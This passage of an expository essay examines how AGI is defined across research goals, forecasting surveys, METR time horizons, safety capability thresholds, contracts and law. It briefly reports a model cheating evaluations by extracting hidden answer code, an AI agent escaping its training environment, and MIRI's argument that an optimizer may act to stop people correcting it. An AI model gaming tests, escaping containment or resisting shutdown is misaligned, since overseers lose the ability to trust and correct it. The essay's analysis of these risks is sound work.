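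Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn that a vague goal is "supercharging bad science". If a paper doesn't specify what would count against its claim, almost any result can seem to support it. They criticize a study that took a model's ability to link objects with their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether people use the word that way. They add that researchers often explore first and then present what they found as if they had predicted it. Salvaggio similarly points out that a bridge bearing weight is evidence that its design works, not that bridges understand gravity.

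"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" criticizes definitions that look purely technical but depend on a view of what is worth doing, a problem it calls "presuming value-neutrality". Its example is universal intelligence. Leike and Hutter's proof supports this criticism, since no theorem determines which reference machine, and so which tasks, should count most.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for cases where researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merit. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because the available computer chips happened to suit them. Researchers now chase top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring money and reputation, even when they are a poor guide to how a system will perform in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that researchers chase scores on Chollet's ARC tests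 too, though he meant the tests as a corrective.

"Generality debt" is their name for putting off hard decisions in the hope that a general system will make them unnecessary. They list eight things that researchers mean by generality, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and its ability to cope with data unlike its training data. A developer who promises generality without choosing among these has put off deciding what the system is for, and therefore how to test it. Salvaggio's example is the hope that AGI will solve climate change, which some people use to justify using more energy now.

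The remaining trap, normalized exclusion, concerns who chooses the goals. Building the largest models takes computing power that few organizations can afford, so a handful of companies have the most influence. Salvaggio notes that labour unions have had little say about AGI, although most people who pursue it expect it to transform work. Psychologists have also had less influence than one might expect, given that they have studied intelligence for generations.

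Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them by different methods, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. This could mean dividing computing power among many projects instead of using most of it for AGI. They propose supporting and benefiting human beings as an overarching goal only if the field must have one. This goal is even less specific than AGI, and people who disagree about what AGI is would probably also disagree about what benefits people. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think democratic debate could help settle what it means.

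Goldfeder and colleagues also want to replace AGI, but with another single goal, SAI. They expect SAI to encourage variety because it requires many specialists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would presumably object that one group would still be choosing the goal for everyone.

### What AI researchers prefer

Salvaggio cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, as support for concentrating on better-defined goals. According to Salvaggio, 77% of the 475 respondents would put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", and the other 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly.

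The result is weaker support than it seems. Respondents can want to build AGI and also want its risks to be acceptable, so those who chose the careful option may still have thought AGI a good goal. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, which seems to describe the same survey, stresses that the priority was a matter of risk and benefit. Asking whether the field should give up AGI as its guiding goal would have tested Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' proposal more directly.

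The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of the respondents worked in academia and 53% were in North America, so the survey is weaker evidence about the companies that build the largest models. Respondents could also choose which themes to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, and warns that people who chose a theme may not be typical. If the questions about AGI worked in the same way, the 77% figure may be based on fewer than 475 people. The survey also predates the spring of 2025, so some respondents may have changed their minds after seeing the models of 2026.

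### Replies in defence of AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They grant that work of this kind, such as DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which openly calls for people to examine their disagreements about goals and risks, could avoid some of the traps. But they answer that people mostly want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word now carries so much hype that no definition will curb it. The hype is a reason to change the word, but a lab could call its goal "a system that matches the median adult on ten faculties" and pursue it exactly as before.

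Another reply is that AGI inspires ambitious research. Salvaggio says that there are already plenty of ambitious problems. This is true, but it doesn't show that researchers would do better to tackle them one at a time. If a single general system could help with many of them, building it might be the quickest way to reach the specific goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives this reply some support. The goal was very specific, with a precise statement and a computer program to check the proof, and a mathematician achieved it with the help of a general-purpose model. The result doesn't show that the money was well spent, because nobody knows what mathematicians would have proved by now with the same computing power and programs designed only for mathematics.

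## How definitions change forecasts

Researchers can work towards a vague goal, but nobody can check a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2040 without deciding what would count as AGI. Forecasters do this by writing resolution criteria, the conditions under which an event counts as having happened. The choice of criteria can move the forecast date for AGI by decades, though for many other events it hardly matters. People forecasting rain in Paris, for example, have to pick a weather station and a minimum amount of rain, but most reasonable choices lead to much the same forecast.

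Suppose that Maya and Tom agree exactly about what machines will be able to do, and when:

| Ability | Year both expect it |
|---|---|
| Pass for a person in a long conversation | 2029 |
| Do most office tasks better than the typical worker | 2032 |
| Outperform top professionals in every office job | 2045 |
| Do every job, including physical ones, better and more cheaply | 2070 |

Suppose Maya and Tom agree that machines will be able to do most office tasks in 2032 and replace people in any job in 2070. Maya uses "AGI" for the first kind of machine, so she forecasts AGI in 2032, while Tom uses it for the second and forecasts 2070. More evidence about machines would not bring their dates together, because they disagree only about what the term means. A survey that averaged their forecasts would report 2051, which neither of them predicts for either kind of machine.

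Agreement on a date can be just as misleading. Priya expects everything in the table to take twice as long from 2026 as Maya and Tom expect, but she counts a machine as AGI once it can pass for a person. Her forecast for AGI is therefore also 2032, so she seems to agree with Maya.

Replacing "most" with "every" can make a large difference too. Suppose machines have a 95% chance of outperforming people by 2040 in each of 20 office occupations. They will almost certainly outperform people in most of them by then. But if the chances are independent, the probability that they outperform people in all 20 is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. One advance can help in many occupations, so real chances are not independent and the actual difference would be smaller.

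### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that wording matters. In the fall of 2023, the study surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent was asked a random subset of the questions.

One question, which 1,714 people answered, was about "high-level machine intelligence", reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another, which received 774 answers, was about "full automation of labor", reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions covered what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

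| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap is odd because occupations consist largely of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too, or be close to it. The gap was also more than 60 years in the surveys of 2016 and 2022. In the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers gave full automation an even chance of happening within 122 years.

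Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Respondents may also have associated occupations more strongly with physical work, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. Quoting only one of the two dates would give a very different impression of what AI researchers expected.

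The form of the question changed the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

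A survey from 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a third definition. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, taken from the occupational database O\*NET, better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Fixing both the list and the year avoids a problem with OpenAI's charter definition, whose list of valuable work changes as machines take it over. The survey's term for this was "human-level machine intelligence", which has the same initials, HLMI, as the "high-level machine intelligence" used in the other surveys. A reader who saw only the initials could easily compare forecasts of two different events.

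These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Three years later, a mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, and a computer checked the proof. Whether this meets the criterion is still a matter of interpretation, because the mathematician guided the search. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof is a clearer case, since one of the company's models produced it.

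### A panel that decides by majority

More recent forecasts come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In April and May it asked them about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

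- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and a date of 2047.

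The assumption is easy to overlook. Someone who held the median expert's views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%). The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That person's even-odds date would be about 2057.

The panel's 2050 and the 2023 survey's 2047 do not show whether opinion has changed, because the two groups of respondents were different and were forecasting different events. The panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows failure on a tenth of the tasks, which makes it easier to meet, but it also sets a high standard of performance and requires a product that people can buy.

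In the panel's question, AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists by this definition. This avoids having to test a system in every office occupation, but panellists have to forecast one another's judgement as well as the technology. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, and expects the others to take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. Critics objected to how an earlier report from the panel handled a question of this kind, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report.

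A footnote to the June results defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. "Top" is more demanding than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks may be less demanding than 90% of them in every occupation. A reader who relied on the footnote would therefore apply the same forecast dates to a somewhat different system.

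### Metaculus's weaker and stronger questions

In January 2020 Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus to predict a modest form of AGI. Metaculus later added a more demanding question. Both list specific tests that a single system has to pass:

| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test like that of the Loebner Prize, a former annual contest | A two-hour test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
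| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns; the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
| Other skills | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a complicated model car |

The system must also be "unified", so a chatbot bundled with a separate game-playing program would not meet the criteria. Under the rule, which the writer Andy Matuschak quotes in his notes, the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a question or report on its progress in words.

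Metaculus forecasters' combined estimate for the weaker question was May 2, 2027, when there were 1,663 of them, and October 17, 2027, when there were about 1,700. Their estimate for the stronger question was September 2032 as of March 15, 2026, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki.

Because a system has to pass every test, each forecast is about whichever test a system passes last. For the stronger question, that may well be assembling the model car. A language model could pass the conversation, the exam and the programming test years before any robot it controlled had the dexterity to assemble the car. The 2032 date could therefore mislead people who want to know when AI will transform office work, even if it proves exactly right.

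### When a system meets the criteria too easily

A precise criterion stands in for something harder to specify, and a system may satisfy one without the other. The tests in the weaker Metaculus question were meant to indicate general ability. But a developer could train one model heavily on ambiguous pronouns, SAT problems and exploring a particular game. That model might resolve the question and still be unable to do a week's work in any job.

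A user of Manifold, a prediction market, had the same worry about the stronger question. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that resolves the Metaculus question will be general enough for the user to feel comfortable calling it AGI. The market gave a 76% chance that the criteria were too weak, although only a handful of people had traded. The Manifold question captures more of what the user cares about, but only by making the answer depend on the user's own judgement.

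Other forecasters respond by making the test harder. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, started from a Metaculus question but required the machine to pass an adversarial Turing test against a human from the top 5% who could consult experts on various topics. A machine could no longer pass by being as vague and ill-informed as an average person. But the group's test is expensive to run, and it still measures whether a machine can seem human, which a very capable machine might be unable to do.

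A forecaster can also choose a precise criterion that isn't very close to AGI. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that a project of his would achieve AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The prediction failed, but even if it had succeeded, the result might have been an impressive theorem prover that couldn't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

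### Forecasting effects

Some forecasters define the event by its effects instead of by specific abilities. Transformative AI, for example, is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. METR's *AGI*, a primer from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also mentions a threshold of 10% annual growth in the world economy. At that rate the economy would double about every seven years, compared with every 23 years at 3%.

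Definitions of this type suit a finance ministry, which cares about growth and employment whether or not the machines behind them are general. They can also lead to quite different forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to place AI in 2040 on a scale of technological impact, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI would reach level 8 or above. Yet the median expert's answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. Many of the experts apparently expect AI to matter as much as electricity without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

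The disadvantage is delay, because companies take years to reorganize around a new technology and laws can slow them further. A system could have all the relevant abilities long before growth figures showed it, so anyone who wanted a warning would get it too late. Effects can also have causes other than those abilities. Salvaggio writes that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested that AGI is any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. A program that staked the money on one fair ten-to-one bet would succeed by luck about one time in eleven.

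### METR's time horizon

Forecasters can also replace the yes-or-no event with a quantity. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which can be written as

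$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $P(t)$ is the model's estimated probability of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is $h$, because the formula gives one half when $t=h$. If $h$ is 10 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing tasks of two and a half hours, which is its 80% time horizon, and a 20% chance of completing tasks of 40 hours.

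METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes the difficulty of a task. People often misread it as how long a model works, but models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a newly hired freelancer could finish in two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time.

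The original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Progress since then has been faster than many people expected. On January 14, 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged this much too conservative by March 5, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She could see her mistake within two months, whereas someone who forecasts AGI in 2050 may wait decades for feedback. The median expert on the institute's panel expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but in May METR already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

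The best models have since become too capable for the original tasks to measure reliably. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was published as an update on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

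The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting faults in the tests, such as extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

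Equal multiples need not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

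Getting a date for AGI from the trend requires choosing a threshold. If the threshold is a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, reaching it from 16 hours would take about seven more doublings. That is about four years at seven months per doubling, or a little over two years at four months, the rate that Newsroom America gives. But the model would have reached 2,000 hours on software tasks, and whether that amounts to AGI still depends on how AGI is defined.

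It might not even mean that the model could do a year's work for a software company. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real work often has unclear aims and depends on other people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, he derived an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

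Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure himself from a different index of ability; METR did not measure it. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If a quarter of a company's requests were impossible for anyone, even a perfect system would never reach 80%. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

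### Ten tasks and a bet

A list of varied tasks is harder to satisfy with one narrow skill. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced a bet on such a list. Gary Marcus is a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

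1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
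7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though some tailoring is allowed. Each task must also be feasible at a modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks.

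The list is more concrete than "AGI", but it had to be amended almost immediately. Marcus and Brundage later specified that the obituaries should match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. After a mathematician raised concerns about the tenth task, they limited it to proofs that rely on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, and set a pass mark of 20 papers out of 20. "Oscar-caliber" can't be defined exactly, so a panel of judges has broad discretion over all ten tasks.

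The choice of tasks also makes the bet about more than human-level ability. Brundage can't win unless AI succeeds at the books, the screenplays or the discoveries, because there are only seven other tasks. As a reader commented when the bet appeared, very few people could do any of those three. Marcus could therefore win even if a machine equalled a capable adult in every kind of office work.

Even so, committing to a list in advance was useful. The AGI Society notes that when Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus could point to these criteria. Nobody could accuse him of inventing them in response to GPT-6 Astra, because he and someone much more optimistic about AI had agreed on them 20 months earlier.

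## Definitions in safety research, contracts and law

Forecasters need written criteria because somebody will have to judge whether they were right. Many arguments about the dangers of AI need much less, because they depend on what a system can cause, not on what people call it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its training environment. The escape was a problem whether or not the agent understood what it was doing or was an AGI.

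### MIRI's working definition

MIRI, which argued for leaving precision until late, uses a deliberately minimal definition in its own work on AI risk: "efficient cross-domain optimization". The phrase comes from MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and means the ability to achieve goals in many domains, relative to the resources used.

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested measuring optimization in bits. One counts the possible outcomes, then counts those that are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieved:

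$$\text{optimization}=-\log_2\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}.$$

A delivery van that has to visit ten addresses can do so in 3,628,800 possible orders. A program that finds the single shortest route scores about 21.8 bits, and a driver whose route is among the best 1% scores at least 6.6. If the program used a million times as much energy as the driver, it might still be less intelligent by MIRI's definition. The scores also depend on which outcomes count as possible. Including routes that pass the same address twice would raise both scores, much as changing the reference machine changes an agent's universal intelligence.

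MIRI concedes that its definition is vague and suggests making it more precise by fixing a standard range of preferences and environments. The range would give more weight to those that matter to people, who care more about whether an AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art.

The definition leaves out how a system achieves its results. MIRI argues that people usually care whether an AI performs well enough to replace workers, or to improve itself without human help, and not whether it has a particular internal feature. MIRI treats consciousness as a separate concern, since machines that could suffer would matter morally whether or not they were dangerous.

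A common argument for danger needs nothing more than this definition and a few assumptions:

1. A system is good at finding actions that lead to some outcome, in many domains.
2. That outcome is not quite what people want.
3. People would try to stop or correct the system, which would make the outcome less likely.
4. The actions it finds may therefore include ones that prevent people from stopping it.

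None of these steps involves understanding or experience, so the argument applies equally to a zombie and to Searle's room, if the room worked fast enough. Arguments about misuse require even fewer assumptions, because correct instructions for making a weapon are dangerous even if the model that wrote them has no goals.

### What a thin definition assumes

One objection is that defining intelligence as optimization implies that every intelligent system pursues goals, so the danger comes partly from the definition. Chen and colleagues imagined an Oracle of Delphi that answers any question correctly but sets itself no goals. Someone who calls it intelligent and accepts that intelligence is optimization may conclude that it must be steering the world toward some outcome, although nothing in its behaviour suggests this.

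The usual reply is that "goal" here describes behaviour. A thermostat brings a room towards 20 degrees without wanting anything, and companies now sell AI agents precisely because they keep working towards a result when something gets in the way. The reply is fair, but it weakens the argument. If a goal is only a tendency to produce certain results, an agent that reliably fixes software has shown that tendency only in software. It doesn't follow from the definition that the agent would also resist being switched off, so that has to be tested by experiment.

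The other objection is that the definition puts everything on one scale. MIRI quotes with approval the view that a useful definition should cover everything from an insect to Einstein, and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer possible. But Deep Blue and a child can't be ranked without deciding how much chess matters, and the philosopher Tim Crane denies that there is a scale of intelligence at all. A single scale also makes it natural to picture superintelligence as a point further along it, with every ability growing together.

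People who worry about AI can accept this and argue instead that a system may be dangerous if it can break into computers, design a pathogen, or do most of the work of AI research, even if it doesn't exceed people at everything. This version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't need a single scale, but it requires more work, since somebody has to say which abilities matter and test for each one.

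### Capability thresholds

AI developers have largely taken this approach in their safety policies. They name specific abilities and say what they will do when a model has them, rather than promising to take precautions when they reach AGI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two capability thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

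Anthropic had to decide again ten weeks later, when it released Mythos 5.2. Its main evidence, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), included an exercise in which teams used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Graders then assessed the teams' reports.

Some results suggest the model is a very capable assistant. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model cited loosely relevant papers and overestimated how new its ideas were. The best report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which is some evidence that expertise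 still contributed something the model didn't. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

That conclusion seems reasonable, because speeding experts up is different from replacing them. But it depends on judging that these scenarios resemble weapons development closely enough, and that a low feasibility score should outweigh a large saving of time. "Functionally replace" also has no numerical threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher score would have changed it, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

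The tests are also slow. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September decision, notes that the decision depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May. A company that releases a new model every few weeks may be tempted to run fewer of the tests that people have to grade.

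Anthropic also writes the thresholds it applies to itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes made by August. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, and so leaves out other ways it might help. Such a change could be an honest correction, but outsiders have the same reason to check it as they have to check a company's definition of AGI.

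A threshold can also be harder to apply when it covers a broader activity. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing METR's estimate that AI was making such research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. "AI research" includes everything from fixing code to choosing what to study, so Anthropic and Mowshowitz can agree on the speedup and still disagree about whether it amounts to automation.

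Even so, these disputes are more useful than the argument over AGI. Disagreements about CB-2 concern feasibility scores and working days, and the answer affects what a company does. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are one model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

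### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft instead made a contract depend on AGI itself. Under their partnership, which began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause from its beginning to its apparent end in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

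The only public definition was the one in OpenAI's charter, which a court could hardly have enforced. Any vagueness was likely to lead to a dispute, because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose from it.

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had replaced the definition with a financial one. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

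This definition is far more exact than the charter's, but it measures profit rather than capability. Narrow products can be worth billions, as Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out, and a machine that matched people at everything might earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The definition did suit the investors, who wanted to know when they would have been paid. It wasn't entirely objective, because the reported wording referred to the ability to generate profits, and someone would still have had to judge in advance what a system could earn.

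A new agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. A panel, like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI, prevents one party from deciding alone. But its members need a definition to apply, and the announcement didn't give one. On February 27, 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, again without stating the definition.

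Two months later they removed most of the need for it. The terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 give Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. These payments are capped and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applies, which fits Greg Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer affected the agreement.

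The companies had replaced the concept of AGI with dates and a sum of money, which an accountant can check. If they had kept the old clause, the announcements that followed GPT-6 Astra might have led to a lawsuit. They dropped it in April, so no payment was at stake when Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's charter still contains another commitment that depends on AGI. According to Willison, the charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race with too little time for safety, so it promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to separate agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger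 would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

The trigger combines a definition of AGI with a forecast, so it has the problems of both. In Brockman's view, OpenAI has already reached AGI, so no rival can get there first and the promise can never apply. If the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, AGI is probably decades away and the promise won't apply for a long time. OpenAI also decides whether a rival shares its values. It could keep competing under almost any circumstances without clearly breaking the promise.

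A promise tied to a capability threshold would be harder to avoid. For example, OpenAI could have promised to help any rival whose model did a stated share of its own research and whose safety plan an independent body had approved.

### How law defines an AI system

Laws can't rely on the parties' good faith to settle what their terms mean. Before there was much AI legislation, an essay on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, argued that regulators needed a usable definition soon and could get one without addressing consciousness, thought and free will. Regulators are interested in what engineers build and whether it is safe. The essay proposed starting from Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, but acknowledged that testers would have to divide intelligence into separate abilities.

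The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Union both define an AI system without using the word "intelligence". The OECD's definition, revised in 2023, covers a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The system does this for an objective, which may be stated or unstated. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses almost the same words. Both definitions say that systems differ in how autonomous they are and in whether they adapt after release, so neither requires a system to keep learning.

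The important word in both definitions is "infers". It separates AI from software that only follows rules people wrote, but some of the results are odd. A program that has learned from past applications to rank job candidates is an AI system, even if it can do nothing else. The European Commission's guidelines exclude, for example, a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by fixed rules of thumb, so Deep Blue, once a famous example of AI, would probably not count.

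Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for, so a broad definition does little harm. The program that ranks job candidates faces strict rules because it affects people's careers, while a chess program would face few even if the Act covered it.

### Computing power as a legal line

For the most capable models, lawmakers have used computing power as that second test. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Engineers often estimate the computing needed to train a language model as

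$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and $D$ is the number of word fragments in the training text. A network with 200 billion adjustable numbers, trained on 10 trillion fragments, takes about $1.2\times10^{25}$ operations.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, which would include the model in this example. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and would not cover the model. California's count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The California law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

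Computing power is a useful criterion because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. It is also a number, so it leaves less room for dispute than a phrase like "functionally replace". But regulators use it as a stand-in for dangerous ability, and a model trained with a lot of computing power can lack dangerous abilities that a model trained with less has.

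The compute threshold can miss capable models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than $10^{26}$ operations each to train, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If his figures include all the computation that California counts, some of the most capable models in the world are not "frontier models" under Californian law.

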